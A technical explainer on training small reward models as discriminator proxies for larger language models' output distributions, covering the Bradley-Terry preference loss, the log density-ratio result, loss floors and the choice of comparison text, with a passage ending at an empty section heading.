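# Small reward models as proxies for the output distributions of larger language models

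## What the proxy is and why anyone builds one

A language model gives a probability to every response it could write to a prompt, and together these probabilities are its output distribution. Researchers sometimes need to know how likely a large model is to write a particular piece of text when they cannot see the model's probabilities, or when computing them would take too much computing power. One workaround is to train a much smaller model, called a reward model, that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. This number, called the score, is high for text that the larger model would write and low for text that it would not. The score serves as a proxy for the larger model's output distribution and takes less computation to produce. Researchers use it to reward another model in training, to filter or rank text, and to measure how much a body of text differs from what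 the larger model writes.

### Drawing from a distribution and evaluating it

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one and appends it to the text. The probability of a full response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose the prompt is "The sky is" and the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.6 and "green" a probability of 0.01. After either word, it ends the response with probability 0.5. The response "blue" then has a probability of 0.30 and "green" has a probability of 0.005, so "blue" is sixty times as likely. Long responses have tiny probabilities. Two hundred tokens at 0.8 each, for example, multiply to about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, so people work with logarithms and compare responses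 with each other.

Sampling from such a distribution only requires sending the model a prompt and keeping the response, which anyone with an account can do with a commercial model. Evaluating the distribution means computing the probability that the larger model gives to an existing response, perhaps one written by a different model. This is harder because it requires the token probabilities. The proxy is an attempt to do a rough form of this evaluation using only samples.

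### How pairs of responses train a reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. An ordinary language model ends in a matrix that turns its internal state into one number per vocabulary token. The reward models in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of how reward models pick up harmful preferences, have a final layer that turns the state into a single number. Lambert describes the same construction in *Lecture 2* of his course on post-training and reads the number off at the last token of the response.

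The training data are pairs. Each pair holds a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. The loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, in which every item has a positive strength and the probability that item i beats item j is i's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is written as e raised to the power of a score, the formula becomes:

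P(i beats j) = sigmoid(score of i − score of j), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The preference loss on one pair is the negative log of the probability that the preferred response beats the rejected one. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all pairs.

If the preferred response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1.5, sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82, about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be about 1.70. The table gives a few more cases.

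| Preferred score minus rejected score | Probability given to the correct order | Preference loss | Correct order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0.993 | 0.007 | yes |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | yes |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | tie |
| −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.70 | no |
| −5.0 | 0.007 | 5.01 | no |

The loss falls as the gap widens in the right direction, with quickly diminishing returns, and becomes large when the gap is wide in the wrong direction. Pairwise accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. TRL, an open-source library for training language models, logs both. Two reward models can have the same accuracy but different losses. If each orders nine pairs out of ten correctly, but one always has a gap of 1.5 and the other a gap of 5, both have an accuracy of 90%. Their average losses are about 0.35 and 0.51, because the second model's one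 error has a much larger gap.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 0.20 as above, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning on its own. Since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the loss also doesn't stop a reward model from adding one constant to its scores on cooking questions and another on tax law questions. Ranking responses to different prompts by score can therefore be misleading.

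### Authorship in place of judgement

Most reward models exist for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to produce responses that people like. An annotator reads two responses to a prompt and marks the better one, and the reward model learns to reproduce such choices. The labels are expensive and somewhat unreliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes them as judgements that people make under particular instructions and time pressure. Two reasonable annotators may disagree, and an annotator may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, add that reward models of this kind often generalise poorly beyond their training data.

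A proxy for a larger model needs no judge, because the preferred response is the one the larger model wrote. The rejected response, or comparison text (many papers say "negatives"), comes from another source, such as a smaller model or the open web. A reward model that learns only to tell two such sources apart is a discriminator. Its architecture and loss can stay the same as before.

The label now records which source a response came from, so annotators have nothing to disagree about, and labeling requires no work beyond the sampling. But the label doesn't measure quality. If the larger model gets a sum wrong and the comparison model gets it right, training still raises the score of the wrong answer. The label also depends on both sources. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* that the ideal score is the log of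 a ratio, the response's probability under the larger model divided by its probability under the comparison text's distribution, up to a constant for each prompt.

### Why not read off the probabilities?

The simplest reason to build a proxy is that many commercial models return only text. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove any request for log-probabilities unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that setting, though GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna are among the models that do. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface that lets developers call Claude through OpenAI's software ignores requests for log-probabilities. *SODA* (2026), a paper on training small models from the text of proprietary ones, treats text-only access as the norm. Even when a service returns log-probabilities, they may cover only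 the tokens its own model has just generated, so the probability of a response from another source remains unknown.

Tokenizers are a second obstacle. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and different model families cut differently, so a word that is one token for one model may be three for another. Many methods for training a small model on a large one compare the two models' probabilities token by token, and Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* that incompatible tokenizers make these methods hard to apply. A reward model avoids the problem because it scores the finished text. This obstacle is narrower than the first, though, because somebody with full access to both models could still add up each model's log-probabilities over a whole response and compare the totals.

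Another reason to build a proxy is to save compute. In one training run, Ma and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 256 prompts at each of 748 steps, which produced about 1.5 million responses to score, each up to 1,536 tokens long. Filtering web text involves far larger volumes. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) estimates that passing 15 trillion tokens through a classifier built on a language model takes about 6,000 hours of Nvidia H100 GPU time. fastText, a very small classifier that works from words and short sequences of words, does the same job in about 1,000 hours without a GPU.

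If the larger model's developer has published its weights, anyone with the hardware can compute its probabilities exactly, and the main remaining reason to build a proxy is cost. Someone with only a few thousand responses to score is probably better off running the larger model.

### Three uses

Ye and colleagues use the score as a training reward. The larger model, GPT-5-Chat, is the teacher, and the students are open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The reward model starts as a copy of the student with a scoring layer added, and it learns to score GPT-5-Chat's response to a prompt above the student's own. The student then trains by reinforcement learning to raise the scores of its responses, while the reward model keeps training alongside it. They call this method generative adversarial distillation. The teacher's probabilities for the student's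 text are unavailable, so without the proxy the student could only copy the teacher's finished responses and would get no feedback on its own.

Filtering selects from text that already exists. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on choosing training data for language models, describes the standard method. A fastText classifier is trained to separate reference text (positive) from raw web pages (negative). It then scores every document in the pool by its predicted probability of being positive, and documents above a chosen percentile are kept. The positives often include text written by larger models. *GneissWeb* (2025) uses two such classifiers, one of them trained on 400,000 documents. Half of these were positives, a mixture of synthetic text and documents that a language model had marked as educational. *MiniCPM4* (2025) includes textbook-style passages written by a language model among its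 positives and draws its English negatives from web corpora such as C4 and The Pile.

These filters are related to the proxy but differ from it in two ways. They read a document without a prompt, and their positive examples are mixtures, so a high score means that the document resembles the mixture, not that a particular larger model would write it. The closest equivalent for responses is rejection sampling, which Lambert covers in the same lecture. It involves generating several responses to a prompt, scoring them all, and keeping the best for further training. If a proxy replaced the quality model, the best responses would be those most like the larger model's.

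When used as a measure of distance, the score summarises a whole body of text. The simplest version needs only a classifier's accuracy. Given equal numbers of texts from two sources, a classifier that is right half the time has found no difference, and one that is always right has separated them fully. *Stylistic Evolution and LLM Neutrality in Singlish Language* (2026), which compares messages from different years and also compares human with synthetic text, converts accuracy into a similarity S = 1 − 2|accuracy − 0.5|, which runs from 0 for perfect separation to 1 for none. Ma and colleagues report an average pairwise accuracy of 0.894 for a discriminator that compared GPT-5 Chat with a student in training. Pairwise accuracy also has a 50% baseline, so the similarity on this scale would be about 0.21. The result depends on the classifier as well as the texts, because a weaker classifier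 detects fewer differences and so gives a smaller distance. The Singlish study therefore treats its measure as relative, suitable for comparing pairs of sources under one set-up.

Dou and colleagues train reward models to measure distance directly. Their models, of 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, take a prompt and two responses as input. In the first stage of training, the preferred example contains two responses from the same language model, and the rejected example replaces one of them with a response from a different model. The language models come from a large and varied pool, so the reward model learns to recognise in general whether two responses share a source, whereas an ordinary discriminator is trained on one pair of sources. Each score requires a reference response from the target model to the same prompt.

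### What a builder has to find out, and in what order

A builder should first check whether the score separates the two sources. Pairwise accuracy on held-out pairs measures this with little compute, but a reward model can achieve high accuracy by detecting a superficial difference. If the larger model opened every response with a heading and the comparison model never did, a reward model that detected only headings would reach 100%. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) describes a related problem for models that operate web pages, where a teacher's text mixes its decisions, such as which button to click, with its phrasing and tone. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* warns that reward models may learn the stylistic signature of whatever model generated their training pairs, so its tests include a separate set of 799 pairs generated by Claude Opus 4.8.

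The heading detector has perfect accuracy, but its score doesn't track the distribution, because it gives every response from the larger model the same score, whether likely or very unlikely. To track the distribution, a proxy must also capture differences in probability among responses, including between two that the larger model might plausibly write. Checking this requires a larger model that exposes its actual probabilities, even if the builder's eventual target does not.

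The last question is whether using the score improves the final product, by a measure that does not involve the score. Resembling the larger model does not guarantee that it will. Ye and colleagues compared two students that began as the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one trained to copy GPT-5-Chat's responses and the other trained on the discriminator's score. The first shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat, but GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated it lower. This question comes last because answering it usually means training a model and testing it. *MiniCPM4* calls this way of checking filtered data "both expensive and indirect".

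The questions are ordered by the resources needed to answer them, which also keeps a builder from reading too much into an early success. Success on one question does not require success on the one before it. For example, a filter whose scores don't track any model's distribution can still improve a training set, but it isn't a proxy for the larger model.

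## What the reward model's score estimates

Suppose a reward model has learned everything that its training pairs can teach it, with one response in each pair from the larger model and the other from the comparison text. Write t(y|x) for the probability that the larger model gives to response y after prompt x, and q(y|x) for the probability of the same response under the comparison text. This ideal reward model returns

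score(x, y) = log [ t(y|x) / q(y|x) ] + c(x)

The fraction is the density ratio, and c(x) is a constant that can differ between prompts. Ma and colleagues prove the result in a few lines of calculus, and it determines most of what a builder can and can't do with the score.

### The proof, one pair at a time

Fix a prompt and leave it out of the notation. Each training pair holds a preferred response drawn from t and a rejected response drawn independently from q, so response i turns up as preferred and response j as rejected with probability t(i)q(j). The preference loss, averaged over all possible pairs, is

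loss = sum over all i and j of t(i) q(j) × softplus(s(j) − s(i))

where s is the score and softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z). This is the loss from before in another form, since softplus(−z) equals −log sigmoid(z).

Sometimes both sources write the same response. The two scores are then equal and the loss on that pair is log 2, about 0.693, whatever the reward model does. Two different responses i and j can meet in two ways. Either the larger model wrote i and the comparison source wrote j, or the reverse. With d for the gap s(i) − s(j), the two cases together add

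g(d) = t(i) q(j) softplus(−d) + t(j) q(i) softplus(d)

to the loss. A wider gap lowers the first term and raises the second. The slope of g is −t(i)q(j) sigmoid(−d) + t(j)q(i) sigmoid(d). Since sigmoid(d) divided by sigmoid(−d) is e^d, the slope is zero exactly when

d = log [ t(i) q(j) / (t(j) q(i)) ] = log [ t(i)/q(i) ] − log [ t(j)/q(j) ]

The slope increases everywhere, so this is the only minimum.

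The same scoring function has to produce the right gap for every pair of responses. This is possible because each desired gap is the difference between two numbers that each belong to one response. Arbitrary gaps could conflict. For example, no scoring function can put i above j by 1, j above k by 1 and i above k by 5. Giving every response the score log [t/q] produces all the desired gaps, so it minimizes every term of the loss. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the gaps, which is why the result includes c(x). Any other change makes at least one gap wrong.

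Bayes' rule gives the same result. Suppose someone sees i and j in random order and knows that each source wrote one of them. The probability that the larger model wrote i is t(i)q(j) / (t(i)q(j) + t(j)q(i)). Dividing the numerator and denominator by q(i)q(j) gives the Bradley-Terry formula, with t/q as the strength of each response. So when the labels record authorship, the Bradley-Terry model is exactly true, and a proxy trained on them needs no assumptions about utility or annotator bias. The model is a substantive assumption when the labels come from human judges. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, list one set of conditions that would justify it: every response has a fixed utility, each annotator compares two biased estimates of utility, and the differences between the biases follow a logistic distribution.

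### What the proof assumes

The theorem assumes a finite set of responses. This does not restrict its use in practice, because any limit on response length makes the set finite, though enormous.

It also assumes that both sources give every response a probability above zero. Plain sampling from a language model satisfies this, because the model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability. Top-k sampling breaks the assumption by allowing only the k most likely tokens at each step. If the comparison source can write a response that the larger model cannot, lowering that response's score always lowers the loss, so no score minimizes it. The score at the end of training is finite but depends on how long training lasted. A response that neither source can write appears in no pair, so the loss does not constrain its score. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced the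 training of a generator against a discriminator, has the same gap, because its proof leaves the discriminator undefined wherever neither the data nor the generator puts any probability.

Sampling settings also have a less drastic effect, because t and q in the formula are the distributions from which the text was actually drawn. Ma and colleagues sample their students at a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely tokens even more likely, so their q is this sharpened distribution rather than the student's raw one.

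The last assumption is that the score can be any function. A real reward model is a network of limited size trained on a limited number of pairs, so it may learn a different score, which depends partly on its size. But the score doesn't need complete freedom. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, study a loss that ranks one true example above K false ones, which is the preference loss when K = 1. They show that if the family of possible scores contains one that is correct up to a constant for each prompt, training with enough data recovers the true distribution for any K of 1 or more. Their false examples come from a distribution that ignores the prompt, but the calculation for a single prompt is the same.

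The spacing of the scores depends on the loss, but their order is more robust. In *On Theoretically Optimal Ranking Functions in Bipartite Ranking*, Uematsu and Lee (2017) find that for every loss in a broad class of convex pairwise losses, the best scores rank items by the likelihood ratio, which is t/q here. Weighting some examples more than others can also change the spacing. *DiVeR* (2026), which trains a discriminator on successful and failed actions, derives the log ratio for its unweighted loss but treats the score from its weighted loss only as a way to rank candidates.

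### A ratio and not a probability

Ma and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a prompt that has only two possible responses, A and B. The larger model generates A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, while the comparison source generates them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. The ideal score is log(0.8/0.2) for A and log(0.2/0.8) for B, so the gap is log 16, about 2.77. This gap corresponds to a ratio of 16, but the larger model is only four times as likely to generate A as B. The other factor of four arises because the comparison source is four times as likely to generate B as A.

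Changing the comparison text changes the gap, even though the larger model stays the same:

| q(A), q(B) | Ideal score of A minus ideal score of B | log q(A) − log q(B) | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.8 | 2.77 | −1.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 1.39 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | −0.81 | 2.20 | 1.39 |

(The sums use unrounded values.)

In the last row, the ideal reward model scores B higher than A, although the larger model generates A four times as often. This ordering is correct because the comparison source generates A even more often than the larger model does. Anyone who reads the score as the larger model's probability of generating a response will wrongly conclude that B is more likely than A.

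The ratio also explains how an ideal reward model can give very different responses the same score. Suppose the larger model always opened with a heading and the comparison model almost never did, but when it did, the rest of its response had the same distribution as the larger model's. Every response with a heading would then have the same ratio, and the heading detector from earlier would be the ideal reward model for this pair of sources.

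The last column of the table shows the remedy. Rearranging the theorem gives

log t(y|x) = score(x, y) + log q(y|x) − c(x)

For two responses to the same prompt, the constant cancels, so adding the difference in log q to the score gap gives the difference in log t. In every row the result is 1.39, or log 4, which is correct. The builder must be able to compute q, which is easy if the comparison text comes from an open model, at the same sampling settings, and impossible if it comes from a second closed model or web pages of unknown origin.

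### The constant for each prompt

Scores for different prompts can't be compared, because c(x) depends on the prompt. This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep the top tenth of a dataset by score, or to measure distance by averaging scores over a body of text.

A builder who can sample from the comparison source, q, can estimate the constant c(x) for each prompt and subtract it. Averaging e^score over responses drawn from q gives e^c(x), since each term q × (t/q) × e^c(x) reduces to t × e^c(x) and the values of t add up to 1. The estimate needs many samples, because a few responses with high scores dominate the average and a small sample will usually miss them. Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, used 100,000 samples to estimate a quantity of this kind for continuations of only 40 tokens.

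Another option is to train on pairs whose two responses answer different prompts. If the prompts on both sides come from the same distribution, the theorem still applies, with each prompt and its response treated together as a single response. The prompt's probability cancels from the ratio, leaving one constant for the whole dataset. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) finds no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt for ordinary preference data. For a proxy, the single constant is one reason to mix prompts. However, the reward model then has a harder function to learn, because it must get the overall level right for every prompt, which training on same-prompt pairs doesn't require.

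### Wide gaps are hard to measure

The log ratio of a whole response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so small differences accumulate. If the larger model assigns each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the comparison model does, the ideal score is about 9.8 above that of a response to which both models assign the same probability. Gaps of 10 or more should therefore be common between long responses.

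Training data carry little information about the size of large score gaps. At an ideal gap of 10, the two responses appear in the expected order about 22,000 times for every time they appear in the reverse order. A training set may well contain no reversals, and without them the loss on these pairs is 0.00005 for a gap of 10 and 0.00001 for a gap of 12, so training barely pushes the reward model toward the right value. Sun and colleagues prove a bound on the error in a score gap that has p(1 − p) in the denominator, where p is roughly the probability of the expected order. This product is 0.25 for evenly matched responses and about 5,500 times smaller at a gap of 10, which makes the bound much looser there. They conclude that comparisons should be between responses with fairly close scores.

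A reward model can therefore separate two sources almost perfectly even when the differences between its scores are badly wrong. Adding log q to such a score gives an estimate of log t with the same error.

### The loss floor

Even the ideal reward model has a positive loss when the two sources overlap, because some pairs are ties and others come in the less likely order. The loss floor is the lowest loss any reward model could reach on a given pair of sources.

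In the two-response example with q = (0.2, 0.8), the larger model supplies A and the comparison source supplies B in 64% of pairs. The reverse happens in 4%, and the remaining 32% are ties. At the ideal gap of log 16, the reward model gives the common order a probability of 16/17. The floor is

0.64 × log(17/16) + 0.04 × log 17 + 0.32 × log 2 ≈ 0.374

With q = (0.7, 0.3), the shares are 24%, 14% and 62%, and the floor is about 0.680. Both reward models are perfect, yet one has a loss of 0.374 and the other has a loss barely below the 0.693 that comes from always predicting 50%. The raw loss therefore mostly measures how far apart the sources are. To judge the reward model itself, a builder has to subtract the floor from the raw loss, which gives the excess loss.

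The next table adds some imperfect reward models. Accuracy counts a tie as half right.

| q(A), q(B) | Score gap, A minus B | Loss | Floor | Excess loss | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.8 | 2.77 (ideal) | 0.374 | 0.374 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.475 | 0.374 | 0.101 | 80% |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 6.00 | 0.463 | 0.374 | 0.090 | 80% |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.374 | 0.319 | 50% |
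| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.54 (ideal) | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0 | 55% |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.680 | 0.013 | 50% |

The reward model with a gap of 1.00 is a worse proxy than the perfect one in the fifth row, even though its loss is much lower. Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, because it also has an upper limit, 80% for the first comparison text and 55% for the second, and any positive gap reaches it.

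For any pair of sources the floor has a compact formula. Let (t, q) stand for the distribution of ordered pairs whose first response comes from the larger model and whose second comes from the comparison source, and let (q, t) stand for the same with the sources swapped. Then

loss floor = log 2 − JS[ (t, q), (q, t) ]

averaged over prompts. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. To compute it, take the midpoint of the two distributions, find how far each lies from the midpoint by the Kullback-Leibler divergence (the average log ratio of the first distribution's probabilities to the second's), and average the two results. The formula follows from the Bayes probability above. The ideal reward model's loss on a pair is −log [t(i)q(j) / (t(i)q(j) + t(j)q(i))], and the denominator is twice the midpoint of the two pair distributions. The factor of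 two becomes the log 2, and the rest is the divergence.

The JS divergence ranges from 0, when the sources are identical and the floor is log 2 (0.693), to log 2, when they never produce the same response and the floor is 0. In the example, the divergence is 0.319 for the first comparison text and 0.013 for the second. These are also the excess losses of the two reward models with a gap of zero.

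Similar results hold for many other losses. The preference loss is the pairwise logistic loss used in learning-to-rank, as *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) points out, so ranking theory applies to it. *Bipartite Ranking* (Menon and Williamson, 2016) relates the lowest possible ranking loss to a divergence between distributions over pairs for a family of losses. It also shows that the regret, the amount by which a loss exceeds this minimum, is a divergence. For the preference loss, the regret is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities of the two orders, averaged over pairs, and it is zero only if every gap is right.

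Computing the floor requires the probabilities from both sources. If both models are open, a builder can draw pairs, replace the scores with the true log ratios and average the loss. This is not possible if the larger model is closed, but the measured loss still limits how small the divergence between the sources can be. No reward model can beat the floor, so, apart from sampling error, the divergence is at least log 2 minus the loss on held-out pairs. For example, a loss of 0.45 means the divergence is at least 0.243, though it may be much larger.

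### Two meanings of a loss near 0.693

A reward model that gives every response the same score has a loss of exactly log 2, and so does a perfect reward model when the two sources are identical. A builder therefore can't tell from the loss alone whether the comparison source matches the larger model or the reward model has learned nothing, perhaps because it is too small or a bug has shuffled the labels.

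Training the same reward model on two sources that certainly differ will catch the bug, but it won't show that the model can detect the particular differences that matter. A second, stronger reward model is more informative. If its held-out loss on the original pairs is clearly lower, the first model missed some difference between the sources. If its loss also stays near 0.693, that is stronger evidence that the sources are similar, though a later reward model could still find a difference.

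The ambiguity is worst when the comparison text comes from a student in training, as in adversarial distillation. As the student's outputs become more like the larger model's, the floor on the discriminator's loss rises toward 0.693. The loss then rises because the student is improving, but it would rise in much the same way if the discriminator were failing. Ma and colleagues add a pool of older student responses to training, which changes q and therefore both the floor and what the score estimates.

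### Where the idea comes from

The practice of estimating a distribution by distinguishing its samples from other samples predates large language models. In *Noise-contrastive estimation*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010) fit statistical models whose probabilities don't add up to 1 and whose total takes too much computation to calculate. They trained a logistic regression to separate real data from artificial noise, using the model's log-density within the regression, and estimated the total as another parameter.

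The discriminator in a generative adversarial network learns to classify single examples rather than compare pairs. Its best output is t/(t + q), as *Dual Discriminator Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) restates, which equals 0.5 everywhere once the generator matches the data. The log-odds of this output are log(t/q), with no free constant, and *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves that the best discriminator of this type is unique. But Ma and Collins show that a one-example classifier has to get the level right for every prompt. If the family of possible scores can't represent those levels, the estimate may stay wrong however much data there is. The pairwise preference loss avoids this problem by leaving the levels free.

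The two losses also have different floors. With equal numbers of examples from each source, the floor for single examples is log 2 minus the divergence between t and q themselves. For the sources with a pairwise floor of 0.374, this is 0.500, so losses from the two kinds of training aren't comparable.

Deng and colleagues used the rule "score plus log q" to build a better language model. Their q was an ordinary model with 203 million parameters, and their target was human-written text. They trained a discriminator to tell real 40-token continuations from the model's own. Adding the discriminator's score to the model's log-probability defines a new distribution, which would match that of the human text if the discriminator were ideal.

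Deng and colleagues measured the result by perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step. On news text, the original model had a perplexity of 17.57. Adding a discriminator with 125 million parameters lowered it to about 14.6, while an ordinary language model with 408 million parameters reached 15.74. The 14.6 is an estimate, because the total that normalizes the new distribution has to be estimated by sampling. At the last token of each continuation, where they could compute the exact value, the estimate was close to it. *Energy-Based Diffusion Language Models for Text Generation* (2024) later applied the same correction to diffusion language models, using the discriminator's score to capture dependencies between tokens that the original model misses.

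## Choosing the text the larger model would not produce

The larger model is usually fixed, but the builder of the reward model has many options for the comparison text. The choice determines what a high score means and how much of the ratio the reward model can learn from a realistic number of pairs.

### What ratio each source produces

The table applies the log-ratio theorem to five sources. It omits the prompt and any constants. In the table, t(y) is the larger model's probability of response y.

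| Comparison text | Ideal score | What raises the score | Can the builder compute the denominator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smaller model's responses | log t(y) − log s(y) | Anything the larger model writes more often than the smaller one | Yes, if the smaller model is open |
| Human responses | log t(y) − log h(y) | Signs that a machine wrote the text | No |
| Responses from several other large models | log t(y) − log of their average probability | Habits peculiar to the larger model | Only if all of them are open |
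| The larger model's responses to other prompts | log t(y) − log of its average probability over prompts | Relevance to the prompt | No, because it depends on t |
| The larger model's ordinary samples, against its best of N | about (N − 1) × log F(y), where F(y) is the share of samples ranked no higher than y | A high place in the judge's ranking | Not useful, because t cancels |

One advantage of a smaller open model is that the builder can compute s(y) and correct the score for it. Both models also give similar probabilities to ordinary grammar and common phrases, so much of what makes a response likely cancels in the ratio. The ratio then reflects the differences between the models, such as tone, layout, and steps in a calculation that the larger model usually gets right and the smaller one usually gets wrong.

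With human text, the score measures how machine-like a response is. Deng and colleagues trained their discriminator on the same kind of contrast, with the labels reversed. Traits that most language models share raise this score, so responses from another company's model can score highly too. Nobody can compute h(y) either. A builder could substitute the probabilities of a language model trained on human writing, but that model's errors would enter the estimate.

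Using several other large models as generators removes from the score the traits they share with the larger model. The average of k probabilities lies between the largest of them and the largest divided by k, so the ideal score for a response is within log k (1.39 for four generators) of its lowest score against any single generator. A response gets a high score only if the larger model is much more likely to write it than every generator is. The qualities that make all good models' answers good also cancel, so the score may accurately measure the ratio of probabilities and still be a poor guide to quality.

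#### Mismatched continuations

In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) took both the preferred and the rejected responses from web pages about mathematics. They cut the text into chunks of 1,536 tokens, using the first 512 as the prompt and the other 1,024 as the response. For each prompt, the true continuation is the preferred response, and the continuations of the other prompts in the batch are the rejected ones. A batch of 32 chunks gives 992 pairs without any generated text or labels. They call the method reward-based scaling.

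If the rejected continuations don't depend on the prompt, the theorem's ideal score is the pointwise mutual information between the prompt and the continuation. This is the log of the ratio of the continuation's probability after this prompt to its average probability over all prompts, and it measures how much the prompt raises the chance of the continuation.

Fan and colleagues wanted a general reward model, so their score doesn't represent any particular larger model. A proxy version would use the larger model's responses to other prompts as comparison text. The scored response and the comparison text would then come from the same model, so its general tendency to use headings would cancel out. Generic responses would score low. For example, if the larger model refuses this prompt with probability 0.3 and refuses prompts in general with probability 0.1, the refusal scores log 3, or about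 1.1. A specific answer that also has probability 0.3 for this prompt, but an average probability of 0.00001 across prompts, scores about 10.3.

Training on 11 million tokens raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by up to 7.7 points on RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models rank better responses first. When the researchers cut the text only at sentence boundaries, the gain was 0.8 points. Their explanation is that cutting without this restriction left neighbouring chunks of the same page in the same batch, so the wrong continuations were often on the right topic. The topic then cancels in the ratio, and the reward model has to learn finer distinctions.

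The results from using the score in training are less impressive. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 26.8% to 42.0% on a set of mathematics problems, but the same reward model raised it to 39.9% even before the reward model was trained on web text.

Fan and colleagues also penalise the squares of the scores, which stops their overall level from drifting between prompts. The penalty shrinks the gaps between scores too, so a proxy trained this way no longer estimates the log ratio exactly.

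#### Lower-ranked samples from the larger model

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses pairs in which one model writes both responses. The model writes N responses to a prompt, and a judge picks the best as the preferred one. If the rejected response is sampled independently of those N, the ideal score for a response is the log of the ratio of its best-of-N probability to its ordinary probability.

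Their formula for the best-of-N probability simplifies to roughly N × F(y)^(N − 1) × t(y) when no single response is very likely. Dividing by t(y) leaves a quantity that depends only on the response's rank. With N = 4, a response at the 90th percentile of the judge's ranking scores about 1.76 above one at the median, however likely the larger model is to write either. The result is a reward model for the judge that contains almost no information about the larger model's output distribution.

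One way to make such pairs useful for a proxy is to rank the samples by the larger model's own log-probabilities. F(y) then rises with t(y), so the ideal score puts the larger model's samples in order of likelihood, which the heading detector could not do. This ranking is possible even with services that return log-probabilities only for the tokens they have just generated. Pukdee and colleagues rank by quality and don't test this idea.

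People usually pair the best sample with a random or the worst sample from the same N, so the two responses aren't independent and the theorem doesn't apply. The lower-ranked response never appears as the preferred one, so widening the gap between their scores always lowers the loss, and no finite scores minimise it. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the scores are bounded, the result approaches the independent version as N grows.

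### When the sources barely overlap

Suppose the larger model always opens with a heading, writes at least 300 words and ends with a question, while the comparison model does none of these. A reward model can then separate the two models' outputs perfectly by learning to detect any one of these habits. Once its loss is close to zero, further training changes it very little.

Three reward models that had each learned a different habit would give conflicting scores to a response with a heading, 100 words and no closing question. We can't tell from the training pairs which score is right, because neither source writes responses like this. A student may write many of them during training, since it can pick up some of the larger model's habits before others.

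Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for a single yes-or-no feature. If the feature appears in a share p of the preferred responses and a share r of the rejected ones, a classifier that sees nothing else has a pairwise accuracy of

1/2 + |p − r| / 2

If bullet points appear in 90% of one model's answers and 10% of the other's, a reward model can identify the source with 90% accuracy from bullet points alone. More data from the same two sources doesn't reduce this accuracy. Equalizing the overall shares isn't enough to prevent the problem, because the reward model also receives the prompt. Suppose one model uses bullet points in 80% of its mathematics answers and 20% of its coding answers, and the other does the reverse. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, both models use bullet points equally often overall,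 but bullet points still identify the source with 80% accuracy within each subject.

Curci and colleagues call such features spurious because they want the reward to follow quality. That label is too strong for a proxy. If the larger model often uses headings, they are part of its output distribution and should raise the score. But an easy cue can be enough to rank nearly every pair correctly, leaving the rest of the ratio unlearned.

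Telescoping density-ratio estimation, which Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann proposed in 2020, is a possible remedy. It places a chain of intermediate sources between the two distant ones, estimates the log ratio between each pair of neighbours, and adds the results. The narrower gaps produce the reversals that wide gaps lack. For example, splitting a gap of 12 into six steps of 2 gives about one reversal for every seven pairs in the expected order at each step, which is plenty to learn from.

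For text, the intermediate sources could be models of intermediate size, or responses that the comparison model begins and the larger model finishes. Each step needs its own scoring layer, and the errors from each step add up. This is a general method for density ratios, so a builder would have to check that it works on long responses.

#### Evidence from direct preference optimization

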